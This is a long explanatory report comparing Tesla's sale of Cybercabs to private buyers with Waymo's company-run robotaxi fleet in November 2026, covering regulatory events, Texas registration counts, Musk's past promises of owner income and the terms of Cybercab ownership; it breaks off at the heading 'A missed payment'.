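# Selling Cybercabs to private owners or running a company fleet: Tesla and Waymo in November 2026

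## The two companies and the events of November 2026

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. The best-known operators in the United States are Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, and Tesla, the electric-car maker run by Elon Musk. Both sell rides, but they differ over who should own the cars. Waymo controls every car in its service. In November 2026, Tesla began offering its Cybercab, a two-seat electric car without a steering wheel or pedals, to private buyers as well. At about the same time, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in all its US markets.

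### The order of events

California acted first, although the news came out in a different order from the decisions. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which oversees driverless cars there, added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones. This was a stop order, a regulator's decision that bars driverless cars from some or all roads. In Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026), DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said it prohibits Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways." The order did not become public until November 17, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

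Tesla sent out invitations to buy a Cybercab during that gap, on November 13, U.S. time. The first reports are dated November 14. *Tesla invites select customers to order their own driverless Cybercab* (Cabral, 2026) was online at 3:30 a.m. Texas time, and *Tesla starts taking Cybercab orders for personal use* (Moon, 2026) followed a few hours later. The California order was not yet public, so the offer was very unlikely to be a response to Waymo's trouble.

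The order and Waymo's response both became public on November 17, in reports such as *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026). Waymo had been offering freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The California DMV has no authority outside the state, so the pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin was voluntary. Rides on ordinary streets continued everywhere, and Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

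That same afternoon, Tesla added 200 more Cybercabs to the Texas state register. Two days later, on November 19, Kothari reported in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that riders in Dallas could order a Cybercab through Tesla's app.

### What counts as driverless

Much of the confusion about Tesla comes from using one name for two kinds of driving, supervised and unsupervised. In supervised driving, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Tesla sells this to car owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. In unsupervised driving, nobody in the car has that duty, and the occupants of a Cybercab would be unable to take over. A robotaxi service with an employee on board to intervene is still supervised, even if the passenger never sees the employee do so.

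Texas law defines automated vehicles using the scale of SAE International, an engineering body that grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* defines an automated vehicle as one that can operate at Level 4 or 5. A Level 4 car can drive without a human driver only under set conditions, the most visible of which is location. Every service in this comparison has a service area, a mapped zone where the company allows its driverless cars to operate. These areas vary widely in size. Waymo's Las Vegas area covered 24 square miles in October, while its Bay Area zone had already passed 330 square miles by the start of September.

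Company staff still help unsupervised cars from a distance when a car is stuck or its software is uncertain how to proceed, which the industry calls remote assistance. Waymo's cars in California stopped for this help about four times per hundred rides in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), which draws on filings with the California Public Utilities Commission.

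### Waymo

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless ride service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. The service grew slowly for years, then quickly. At the start of 2025, Waymo operated commercially in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. According to Waymo (2025), it gave 15 million rides that year, out of a little over 20 million in its history to that point.

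Published counts of Waymo's cities disagree, but the company's announcements explain most of the difference. In July, Quartz (2026) listed eleven areas: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Phoenix, San Antonio and San Francisco. Denver, San Diego and Tampa followed at the start of September, and Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) gives the total as 14. Las Vegas, where Waymo was extending an existing service to the airport by October 21, makes 15, which is also Potter's count. CNN's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13 and attributes the figure to Waymo, but it matches no stage of this list. Nor can it be explained by leaving out Austin and Atlanta, where passengers could summon a Waymo only through Uber's app, as the radio station WNAX reported in February,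 because the CNN report includes Austin among the freeway areas. The count of 15 is therefore more reliable.

Waymo's fleet grew from 3,871 vehicles in June to 4,488 in November, according to recall filings cited by the forecasting site FutureSearch. About half of the cars operate in California. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) gives a Bloomberg breakdown from the start of September, with more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and a few dozen each in Denver and San Antonio. Unnamed sources told the news site Semafor in October that Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf). Waymo added about 600 cars between the June and November filings and would need about 3,500 more before the new year to meet the 2026 target, which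 looks out of reach.

Waymo's latest figure for weekly paid rides is 500,000, from March 2026, reported in InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. That is probably too low now, because California alone accounted for about 357,000 rides a week in September, a record for the state, and Waymo has opened five more areas since March. FutureSearch, an outside source, estimates the total at 550,000 to 700,000, based on miles and fleet size. Waymo's goal was a million a week by the end of the year.

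Waymo has driven more driverless miles than any other US service, with more than 270 million by the end of June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco alone. Most of its cars are Jaguar I-PACE electric SUVs, but a newer van, the Ojai, is doing a growing share of the work. Both vehicles have cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

### Tesla

Tesla entered the business five years later, relying only on cameras. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with employees on board to intervene. Tesla began removing them in January 2026, according to Particle.news' *Waymo’s Texas Robotaxi Fleet Vastly Outnumbers Tesla’s, DMV Records Show*. For most of its history, the service has used the Model Y, an ordinary Tesla with a steering wheel and pedals.

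The Cybercab joined Tesla's robotaxi service on September 3, 2026. Tesla had first shown the car in October 2024 and started production in April 2026. The launch was small. ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes dozens of gold-coloured cars on the streets of Austin and an invitation-only evening event. At the time, Tesla had a little over 200 robotaxis running without safety drivers in six cities in Texas and Florida, according to the monitoring site RobotaxiTracker. Waymo had more than 4,000.

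Austin was the only city where people could ride in a Cybercab until the Dallas launch in November. Tesla already had a busy Model Y service in Dallas, which had run 24 hours a day with nobody in the driver's seat since November 11. Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone on August 4, after carrying nearly 150,000 people from its waiting list since February (Waymo, 2026). Dallas and Austin are therefore the two cities where a passenger can compare a Cybercab with a Waymo directly.

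The number of cities Tesla serves depends on the date and on whether one counts places where a human supervises the cars. In mid-November, *如果Cybercab真能赚钱，特斯拉为什么要卖给你* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), listed six cities with unsupervised cars: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Kothari's list from November 19 adds Fort Worth and San Antonio. Both treat the San Francisco Bay Area separately because a human driver still supervises Tesla's cars there.

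Tesla's progress is easiest to follow in miles, because a weekly ride count comparable to Waymo's half million is hard to find. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* cites the company's figure of one million unsupervised miles in early September, and the total was close to two million by the end of that month. That is fast growth from a small base. Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter alone, more than sixteen times Tesla's total unsupervised miles. Only half of those Waymo miles had a passenger aboard, but that half is still far more than Tesla's total.

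### The Texas register

In Texas, Tesla has nevertheless caught up with Waymo on paper. Since May 28, 2026, companies have needed authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers or goods there without a human driver. Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced the rule and a public lookup page, and reporters and hobbyists have counted the cars listed on the page ever since.

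In the first count, Waymo had 577 vehicles, according to Quartz (2026), and Tesla had 42, fewer than the lesser-known Avride and Nuro. Tesla moved ahead for the first time on November 10, and in the middle of the month it had 1,302 vehicles, including 573 Cybercabs, to Waymo's 1,297. Waymo then regained the lead by 15 cars but lost it again on November 17, when Tesla added 200 Cybercabs, as the Chinese portal Ifeng reported in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). The latest figure is 1,107 Cybercabs registered in Texas, reported after a day on which Tesla added 285 cars (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*).

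| Register as of (2026) | Tesla, all cars | Cybercabs among them | Waymo | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 42 | – | 577 | Particle.news |
| Early September | 420 | 45 | – | TechRadar |
| Mid-November | 1,302 | 573 | 1,297 | 虎嗅网 |
| November 17 | 1,507 | 773 | 1,321 | 凤凰网 |
| November 26 | – | 1,107 | – | Hale |

These figures count the cars a company has permission to use. Once Texas has approved an operator, the operator adds and deletes vehicles on its own list, and an entry does not show where a car operates or whether it has ever carried a passenger. In early September Tesla had 420 cars on the Texas list, about twice the number that RobotaxiTracker found running unsupervised in Texas and Florida together. In the days before the Dallas launch, a video showed more than 50 Cybercabs in a car park there. Riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs registered by late November.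 That number is a minimum, since riders will miss some cars, but it suggests that much of the fleet was idle.

Waymo's entries in the register need the same caution. Herger relays a Bloomberg breakdown that puts roughly 500 Waymo cars in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio at the start of September. Ten weeks later, the register listed 1,297. New deliveries and cars in preparation may each explain part of the increase. Texas has less than a third of Waymo's national fleet, so a lead of five or even 186 cars there doesn't change which company has the larger fleet nationally.

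The register will become a less reliable guide to Tesla once private buyers take delivery, which Tesla has planned for December. Texas requires no authorization for a car that an individual owns and operates for personal use, so a privately owned Cybercab in Austin need not appear in the count, even though it lacks the same controls as the Cybercabs that do.

### Two models, one of them mixed

Waymo controls its cars, earns money from the rides and is responsible for what the cars do, even when the customer books through Uber. It loses the fares when the cars cannot work. A Cybercab buyer owns the car, but Tesla still decides where it may drive and charges a monthly fee, the Autonomy Subscription, without which it does not drive. So far, these sales are a small addition to a company fleet much like Waymo's. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, told investors in October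 that the deliveries at the end of 2026 would be a limited trial to help the company learn about private ownership, delivery and fleet management. Musk said that Tesla would keep most Cybercabs for its own ride service.

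## Musk's promise that owners would earn money from their cars

Keeping most Cybercabs for Tesla's own service reverses Musk's original plan, in which customers' cars would carry most of the passengers and Tesla would add its own only where customers had too few. An owner-contributed robotaxi is a privately owned car whose owner lets a company use it in its ride service in return for a share of the fares. Musk has promised a service using these cars for ten years, but Tesla has so far run its robotaxi business with its own cars.

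### From the master plan to Autonomy Day

Musk (2016) told owners in *Master Plan, Part Deux*, a post on Tesla's website, that they would be able to add their car to a shared fleet by tapping a button in Tesla's phone app. The car would then earn money while they were at work or on holiday. Musk expected the income to cover much of the monthly loan or lease payment and sometimes to exceed it. He reasoned that owners use most cars for only 5% to 10% of the day, so a car that could work the rest of the time would be worth several times as much as one that could not. He gave no launch date. He thought worldwide regulatory approval would take something like 6 billion miles of driving, and Tesla's cars were then collecting a little over 3 million miles a day. At that rate, reaching 6 billion would have taken about five and a half years.

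Musk gave dates and dollar figures in April 2019. On April 12, Electrek's *Tesla vehicles are now ‘appreciating assets’ due to self-driving capability* (2019) reported a remark from his interview with the MIT researcher Lex Fridman. In the transcript, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*, he says that the cars then in production already had the hardware for full self-driving and that software updates would supply the rest, so a buyer was getting "an appreciating asset, not a depreciating asset." This was a large claim, because almost all cars lose value from the day they are sold. Musk stood by it in July when a follower on social media asked whether he was joking, according to Bloomberg's *Musk stands by his 'really dumb' Tesla appreciation claim* (2019).

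Ten days after the interview appeared, Tesla held an event for investors called Autonomy Day. Musk presented the "Tesla Network", which he described as a mixture of Uber and Airbnb. Any customer could add or withdraw a car, and Tesla would keep 25% or 30% of the revenue, according to the remarks collected in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019). He expected the software to have all its features by the end of 2019 and to need no human attention by the second quarter of 2020. He also expected regulators in at least some places to approve it by the end of 2020.

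Musk also forecast more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 (quoted in full in The Drive's *Tesla Network Promises One Million Robotaxis on the Road by 2020*). The number was a forecast of car production. Electrek's *Tesla unveils ‘Robotaxi’ plan for self-driving ride-sharing network next year* explains that Tesla would have built over a million cars with the necessary hardware by the end of 2020, and that they would all depend on a single software update to become robotaxis.

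### The arithmetic behind $30,000 a year

Musk told the investors that each car would make about $30,000 a year in gross profit. *The Economics Of A Tesla Robotaxi* (Sonnad, 2020) lists Tesla's disclosed assumptions: a fare of about $1.00 a mile, running costs of $0.18 a mile and 90,000 miles a year. Haydn Sonnad, who co-founded the transport company Tesloop, viewed the idea favorably.

With those inputs, if a passenger paid for every mile, the car would take in $90,000, cost $16,200 to run and leave $73,800, far more than the published $30,000. The published figure is right only if about half the miles are empty, or driven without a passenger, for example on the way to a pickup or a charger. The calculation is then as follows.

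| Step | Per car and year |
|---|---|
| Miles driven | 90,000 |
| Miles with a paying passenger (half) | 45,000 |
| Fares at $1.00 a mile | $45,000 |
| Running costs at $0.18 on every mile | $16,200 |
| Gross profit before Tesla's cut | $28,800 |
| Tesla's cut at 30% of fares | $13,500 |
| Left for the owner | $15,300 |

The $30,000 was a figure for Tesla and the owner together. Fortune (2019) put the owner's part at $21,000, or 70% of the profit. But Musk had described Tesla's cut as a share of revenue. If the owner also pays the running costs, a 30% cut for Tesla leaves the owner $15,300, and a 25% cut leaves $17,550. So the owner would get little more than half of the headline figure even if every assumption held. Tesla had disclosed little about how it would divide the costs, and Sonnad thought that splitting revenue instead of profit would cause trouble, since cars in different kinds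 of service cost different amounts to run.

The owner's income also depends heavily on those costs. With half the miles empty and a 30% cut, it falls to zero when the car costs $0.35 a mile to run, slightly less than double Tesla's figure of $0.18. Sonnad already considered $0.18 "optimistically low" for a figure that was supposed to cover cleaning and maintenance.

Tesla multiplied the yearly profit of $30,000 by a working life of 11 years to reach $330,000 per car. At 90,000 miles a year, the car would cover 990,000 miles, which fits Musk's statement that Tesla designed its cars to last a million. He also valued a self-driving Tesla in the network at about $200,000. He did not explain that figure, but the 11 years of profit, discounted at 10% a year, have a present value of about $195,000. Because a Tesla started at less than $50,000, he said it was "financially insane" to buy any other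 make.

Musk acknowledged that Tesla's battery at the time would last only 300,000 to 500,000 miles. At 90,000 miles a year, it would wear out after three to six years. He expected a million-mile battery to go into production in 2020.

It is also unclear when owners would use their cars themselves. Ninety thousand miles a year is 247 miles a day, or more than 12 hours of driving at an average of 20 miles an hour in city traffic. It would be hard to fit in that much driving if the car also took its owner to work and back. Musk did not specify whether the $30,000 assumed full-time or part-time lending. He said of some of his figures, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there," according to The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019).

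### How analysts received it

Wall Street analysts were mostly unconvinced. Jeffrey Osborne of the investment bank Cowen called the robotaxi plan "half-baked" in a note that Teslarati reported. He doubted that Tesla could beat Nvidia at chips, Google at software and the existing ride-hailing companies at ride-hailing, all at the same time. Dey reports in *Tesla Analysts Are Skeptical of Bold Autonomy Plans Ahead of Results* that the test drive after the event also impressed Osborne less than rides he had taken at trade shows in the previous two years. Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley and Craig Irwin of Roth Capital focused more on the timing. Tesla was about to publish quarterly results, and both suspected that it wanted to distract investors from them.

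Jed Dorsheimer of Canaccord Genuity was among the supporters, with a "Buy" rating and a price target of $391. He wrote that Tesla would gain market share if "anything remotely close to the timeline" came true, according to Benzinga.

ARK Invest, Cathie Wood's fund company, was the most persistent believer. It responded to Autonomy Day with a financial model of a single robotaxi, and by 2021 it was forecasting that Tesla would earn $327 billion from driverless rides in 2025 if it launched a service. CleanTechnica's *Diving Into Ark Invest’s Tesla 2025 Analysis* (2021) worked backwards from that figure, assuming 32 million Teslas built by 2025, 70% of them in the network, a fare of $1 a mile and a 30% cut for Tesla. Under those assumptions, each of the 22.4 million cars in the network would have to carry paying passengers for about 133 miles a day.

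Sonnad's own model, which he called mildly optimistic, projected 2.75 million Teslas in the network by 2026, with private owners making $21 billion in profit that year. He also saw a problem that the Autonomy Day figures left out. Picking up and dropping off passengers in a city often means stopping illegally, and he expected this to hold back urban robotaxis for years. He thought long highway trips between cities would be easier, but robotaxi companies have since started with city streets.

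ARK's later forecasts show how much of Tesla's valuation came to depend on the idea. In June 2024, its share price target for 2029 implied a rise of about 1,350%, according to Fortune (2024). In a scenario without a robotaxi network, which ARK considered unlikely, the target was about $350, a rise of 95%. A year later, ARK Invest's *Tesla Prepares For Its Robotaxi Rollout In Austin* (2025) estimated that robotaxis could make up about 90% of Tesla's enterprise value in 2029. These forecasts about Tesla's shares could prove right even if car owners earn nothing, because Tesla can run the same network with its own cars and keep all of the fares.

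Deepwater, an investment firm that supports Tesla, raised a more awkward objection for owners. Its *The world needs autonomy* accepts that autonomous cars could be used seven or eight times as much as private cars are now, which could lower the cost per mile by 65% to 75%. But only cars in a fleet would benefit. The United States has about 260 million cars and light trucks, and drivers use only about 2 million of them for Uber and Lyft. If even 1% of private cars joined a ride service, those 2.6 million cars would outnumber all the cars doing this work today, and their owners would want each one to work far more hours. Lower fares would bring in new passengers but would also reduce the $1.00 a mile on which the owner's income depends.

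### The Cybercab unveiling and the Austin launch

Fortune (2024) was still citing the promised $30,000 in September 2024, five years after Autonomy Day, and noted that inflation had raised the figure to about $37,000. In July 2024, Musk had told shareholders that anyone who did not believe Tesla would solve autonomy should sell the stock.

On October 10, 2024, Musk unveiled the Cybercab at a film studio in California. In 2019 he had predicted a car without a steering wheel or pedals within about two years, at a cost that might fall to $25,000 or less. The target price was now below $30,000, and people would be able to buy the car for personal use, according to Creative Strategies' *Tesla Robotaxi and the Future of Autonomy*. Musk also suggested that individuals could run small fleets of Cybercabs as a business. This was a considerable change from the 2016 idea, in which owners would earn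 something on the side from a car they had anyway. Someone who buys a small fleet to earn fares loses the whole investment if the fares don't come.

Investors had hoped for more detail from the event, according to the reactions Quartz collected. Those RBC Capital Markets surveyed there said it lacked real numbers, and Morgan Stanley called it "disappointing". Nancy Tengler, whose investment firm owned Tesla shares, expected the vagueness to disappoint the market. J.P. Morgan's analysts noted that the shares had risen 68% since April, to $238.77, and that Tesla's sales, earnings and cash flow did not explain the rise. Tesla's stock fell the next morning, while Uber and Lyft each gained more than 8%. Axios' *Tesla's much-hyped robotaxi event fails to impress* (2024) reports that John Colantuoni of Jefferies called the event "a best-case outcome" for Uber and Lyft. It adds that several other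 analysts liked what they saw.

On Tesla's earnings call in January 2025, Musk acknowledged that people had called him the boy who cried wolf, but told investors that "there's a damn wolf this time and you can drive it." The transcript in Fortune (2025) also records his complaint that few people understood Tesla's ability to "monetize the fleet". In April the company was planning for a self-driving fleet of several million cars by the middle of 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

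The service that opened in Austin on June 22, 2025, charged a flat $4.20 and used cars that belonged to Tesla. Condon (2025), in *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*, recalled that Musk had promised in 2019, and again a year later, that driverless taxis would arrive "next year". The launch fulfilled part of that promise about five years late, since Tesla now had a robotaxi business. However, it ran on a company-owned fleet, which the master plan had treated as a supplement to customers' cars.

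### Which assumptions have had a test

The timetable was wrong, and so was the assumption that a software update could put a million cars into service at once. Tesla had a little over 200 self-driving cars in September 2026, when the 2025 plan called for millions.

Musk's promise also assumed that the cars could work anywhere. At Autonomy Day he dismissed rivals who restricted their cars to mapped zones, saying, "If you need a geofenced area, you don't have real self-driving." Tesla's robotaxis now operate only in service areas too, so an owner hoping to lend out a car in a town outside those areas could not earn anything from it, however good its software.

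Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla's cars covered 7,000 miles in their first month in Austin, or 20 miles per car per day. That is a twelfth of what the 2019 model required, but the opening weeks of a small trial are a poor test. In September 2026, Tesla's unsupervised cars added almost a million miles. If about 200 cars drove all of those miles, each averaged around 170 miles a day, though that average would be lower if the fleet grew during the month.

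Waymo is the better comparison because its service is large and mature. In the third quarter of 2026, it drove 33.3 million miles in California, where it had roughly 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles. That works out to about 170 miles per car per day, or 63,000 a year. Half of those miles were empty, so the share of empty miles implied by Tesla's 2019 figures was realistic. But Tesla's 90,000 miles a year look much too high, even for a company fleet that works full time. At 63,000 miles, with everything else unchanged, the owner's $15,300 falls to about $10,700.

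The million-mile lifespan has had no real test. Even a car driven 90,000 miles a year since the Austin launch would have covered only about 130,000 miles by now. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, explains in *Elon Musk Outlines How Teslas Will Be Worth Five Times* that lifespan matters so much because a taxi wears out almost entirely by the mile, while a private car also ages by years. The average car in California lasts about 20 years and 200,000 miles, so driving it five times as much mostly wears it out sooner. Musk put the cost of a Model 3 robotaxi at under $38,000, which is less than 4 cents a mile over a million miles. Over 200,000 miles it is 19 cents a mile, more than Tesla's figure for all the running costs.

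Resale values are the clearest market evidence against Musk's promise. CleanTechnica's *Counterargument to Tesla Cars with Full Self Driving (Unsupervised) Appreciating in Value* (2025) describes its writer's 2019 Model 3, which cost $47,190 with the self-driving package. In January 2025 Tesla's trade-in offer was well below $20,000. One car proves little, but Electrek's *Elon Musk’s biggest lie* reports that Teslas generally were losing value faster than the rest of the market.

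### MisterGreen

The Dutch company MisterGreen had bet its whole business on those resale values. It leased only Teslas, in the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany. A leasing firm buys a car, collects monthly payments for a few years and then sells it. It sets the payments according to the resale price it expects, so it bears the loss if used prices fall in the meantime.

Lambert (2026), in *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn't sell you one*, says that the leasing firm MisterGreen bought more than 4,000 Teslas because it believed they would hold their value and eventually earn robotaxi income. By September 2025 the company was struggling to survive. NL Times' *Tesla leasing firm in crisis after losing €41.3 million in value* (2025) attributes the €41.3 million loss to used-car prices. If the loss covered 4,000 cars, it was roughly €10,000 per car.

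MisterGreen's business came to an end in December 2025. Lambert writes that the bet bankrupted the company, but *Tesla residual values sink Dutch single-brand leasing firm MisterGreen* (newmobility.news, 2025), which relies on the company's press release, describes a winding-down. MisterGreen could not find a buyer willing to take on its debts, so it sold its Dutch and Belgian cars to Rebel Lease. Van Mossel agreed to take over the German business, with about 250 customers and 600 Teslas (Van Mossel, 2025).

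Two things had gone wrong for MisterGreen, one more damaging than the other. One was that Tesla repeatedly cut the prices of its new cars over about two years. Buyers rarely pay more for a used car than for a similar new one, so each cut also lowered the value of the cars MisterGreen already owned. Electrek (2025) stresses the robotaxi promise more than the other accounts do, but it also attributes the write-downs to the price cuts.

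Other fleets' experience supports this. Hertz announced plans in 2021 to buy 100,000 Teslas, but its arrangement with Tesla deteriorated as resale values fell (Fortune, 2024). In January 2024 it decided to sell 20,000 electric cars. Sixt, Europe's largest rental company, had said a month earlier that it would drop Teslas, and the software company SAP stopped offering them to employees because the changing prices made planning difficult (Fortune, 2024). These companies used their Teslas as ordinary rental and company cars and still had trouble with the falling prices, so the price cuts are enough to explain MisterGreen's loss in value.

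The missing robotaxi income affected MisterGreen less directly. The company had never earned fares, so none of the €41.3 million can be attributed to losing them. But the expectation of fares helps explain why a leasing firm would buy only one make of car, with nothing to offset a fall in its price. A working robotaxi network might also have limited that fall, because buyers would have competed for a used Tesla that could earn its owner $15,000 a year, whatever a new one cost.

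### From car owners to fleet buyers

On September 3, 2026, the day the Cybercab entered service, Tesla began circulating a form asking businesses whether they were interested in "Cybercab fleet vehicle purchasing". Lambert says a company would buy the cars, run them on Tesla's network and share the revenue with Tesla. He doubts that Tesla would sell such cars if they were profitable to run. The form commits neither side to anything, but it shows that Tesla now has in mind an outside owner with capital and staff, closer to MisterGreen than to the commuter of 2016 whose car would earn money while its owner was in the office.

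Some Tesla owners paid up to $15,000 for Full Self-Driving with the prospect of taxi income, but Lambert reported in September that none of them could run a car as a robotaxi. Their software still requires supervision. A private Cybercab will not have that limitation, but Tesla's terms forbid the buyer to earn fares with it.

Private deliveries in 2026 are limited to a trial, so customers' cars could play a larger role in 2027 at the earliest. In January 2025, Musk told investors to expect "an epic 2026 and a ridiculous '27 and '28", but he was talking about the company as a whole and gave no date for owners.

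## What a Cybercab buyer gets, pays and gives up

Without fares, a private Cybercab has to be worth its price as transport. The buyer owns the car but needs Tesla's continuing consent to drive it, lend it or sell it. *Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms, drawing on the initial sales agreements, which the news site Axios obtained. Other reporters have added details from the order page and the subscription terms.

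### The price and the subscription

The car costs $29,990 before tax. Invited customers reserve one with a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit, according to Klender's *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (2026). The first deliveries were due in Austin in December 2026, but TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026) notes that Tesla does not guarantee the date. The car has two seats, a 21-inch touchscreen and 20.1 cubic feet of luggage space, according to Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*.

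The Autonomy Subscription costs another $299 a month, with the first month included in the purchase. It covers the driving software, connectivity, roadside assistance and routine maintenance, including tires and windshield replacements. EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026) also lists remote support. The owner still pays for registration, insurance, parking, charging and cleaning.

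Some of the $299 therefore replaces bills that the owner of an ordinary car would pay separately. That is still a lot for a car at this price. A full year costs $3,588, or 12% of the purchase price, and TechSpot calculates that the payments come to about $17,600 over five years.

The fee could also rise. Tesla has to give only 30 days' notice of an increase, and it takes an owner's continued use of the service after a change in the rules as agreement. Tesla charges owners of its other models $99 a month for Full Self-Driving, and those who find that too expensive can cancel and drive themselves, but a Cybercab owner who refuses an increase can't use the car.

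Only invited customers can order. Tesla has no public order page and does not disclose how it chooses people, according to TechRadar's *You can now buy your own Tesla Cybercab*. It also has not announced how many cars it will sell this way. One known customer is Marques Brownlee, who reviews technology on YouTube. He had promised to shave his head if Tesla delivered a Cybercab for less than $30,000 before 2027, and the price is $29,990. Brownlee placed an order after Musk called him a chicken, as Malik reported in *MKBHD Orders a Tesla Cybercab to Decide Head-Shaving Bet* (2026). TechRadar thinks Tesla quite possibly invited him because of the bet. If so, Tesla chose at least one of its first customers partly for the publicity.

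### Musk's view of the fee

Musk himself called the $299 monthly fee too high within hours of Tesla announcing the sale on November 13. 钛媒体's *马斯克称Cybercab每月299美元自动驾驶订阅费太高* reported his reply on X at 3:13 p.m. Beijing time on November 14, which was 1:13 a.m. in Texas. According to 新浪汽车's *299美元月费约1%车价* (2026), he was answering Brownlee. Musk thought the fee should match what owners of other Teslas pay for FSD and connectivity, about $115 a month.

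That comparison is roughly right on price, since FSD (Supervised) at $99 and Tesla's Premium Connectivity at $9.99 add up to about $109. But the Cybercab plan also includes maintenance and tires, and its software drives without supervision. Musk did not say whether a $115 plan would still include everything in the $299 plan. The price of FSD may also change. Schock, a German writer who covers Tesla, points out that Musk had previously talked of raising it when unsupervised driving reaches customers' cars in 2027.

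Tesla had not changed the fee by early December. The order page still showed $299 on November 15, according to EconoTimes, and Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* gave the same figure on December 3. A cut to $115 would save an owner $184 a month, or $2,208 a year. So far the cut has only been mentioned on social media, and the agreement does not oblige Tesla to make it.

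### Where the car can go

The Cybercab drives only in areas where Tesla has enabled it. Potter lists eight supported cities, five in Texas and three in Florida, which are the same eight where Tesla already runs unsupervised robotaxis. *Cybercab kaufen* (Schock, 2026), which summarizes a report by the Tesla news site Teslarati, names only the five Texas cities as delivery locations, so buyers in Florida may have to wait longer for a car. Musk said on X that sales would extend to the whole country once regulators approve, but gave no timetable.

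The service areas cover only parts of the eight cities, so a buyer can live in one of them and still be outside the area served. Tesla can change the boundaries, and the map for private cars may differ from the map for its ride service. A person who can order a Cybercab ride from home therefore can't assume that their own Cybercab could make the same trip.

Travel between cities is harder still. Tesla supports both Austin and Dallas, but the car must stay inside the defined areas, and the two cities are about 200 miles apart. Unless Tesla opens the highway between them, an owner in Austin who wants to visit Dallas needs another car or a trailer. Muller includes road trips among the freedoms that the agreements restrict or make subject to Tesla's approval. The restriction may be a minor nuisance for a household with a second car, but it probably rules out the Cybercab for one that hoped to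 replace its only car.

Moving to another city raises the same problem and is more expensive. An owner who moves from Austin to Houston would have to have the car transported once, but could presumably use it again if the new address is inside the area for private cars. An owner who moves to Denver could not use the car there at all. Canceling the subscription would end the monthly payments, but the owner would need Tesla's permission to sell the car and recover any of the purchase price.

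An owner could also lose the use of the car without moving house, if Tesla redrew the boundary. The reported terms contain no refund or guaranteed buyback for this case. Tesla's agreement for FSD (Supervised), which covers its ordinary cars, limits reimbursement in a disagreement to one monthly subscription payment. If the Cybercab agreement had the same limit, an owner whose $29,990 car had become useless could claim at most $299 under the subscription.

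### Who can use it, and for what

A Cybercab owner generally cannot lend the car to anyone without riding along, though Tesla can authorize exceptions through its app. This restriction removes much of the convenience of a driverless car, because many of the most useful errands involve sending it to somebody else.

A parent who wants the car to collect a 15-year-old from sports practice would need Tesla's approval, because the parent would not be aboard and the trip would break the general rule. Muller leaves open whether an owner could send the car for a spouse or a teenager. An exception in the app looks like the obvious solution for a spouse.

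It is more doubtful that Tesla would let a private Cybercab carry a minor alone. Tesla's *FSD Supervised Rideshare Terms of Service* requires an adult to accompany a minor for the entire ride, even though a human driver is present. Those terms do not cover private Cybercabs, but Tesla is unlikely to be more lenient about a child alone in a car with no driver. A parent could ride along, but the car has two seats, so they could bring only one child home.

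Owners also need Tesla's authorization to earn money with the car, whether through ride-hailing, deliveries, rental platforms or Tesla's own robotaxi network. Customers' cars might be able to join that network between April and June 2027, according to a remark by Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, reported by TechSpot. Because the agreement only requires permission, Tesla could let owners' cars work as robotaxis later without a new contract. But a buyer in December has no right to that permission and no terms for sharing the fares.

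Schock reports that owners may not wrap the car in colored film, tint its windows or change its wheels unless Tesla or an authorized provider does the work. Repeated safety or misuse violations, which Tesla calls strikes, can lead to a one-week suspension of the autonomous functions. Because a Cybercab can't be driven manually, as other Teslas can, its owner would be unable to use the car that week.

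### A missed payment

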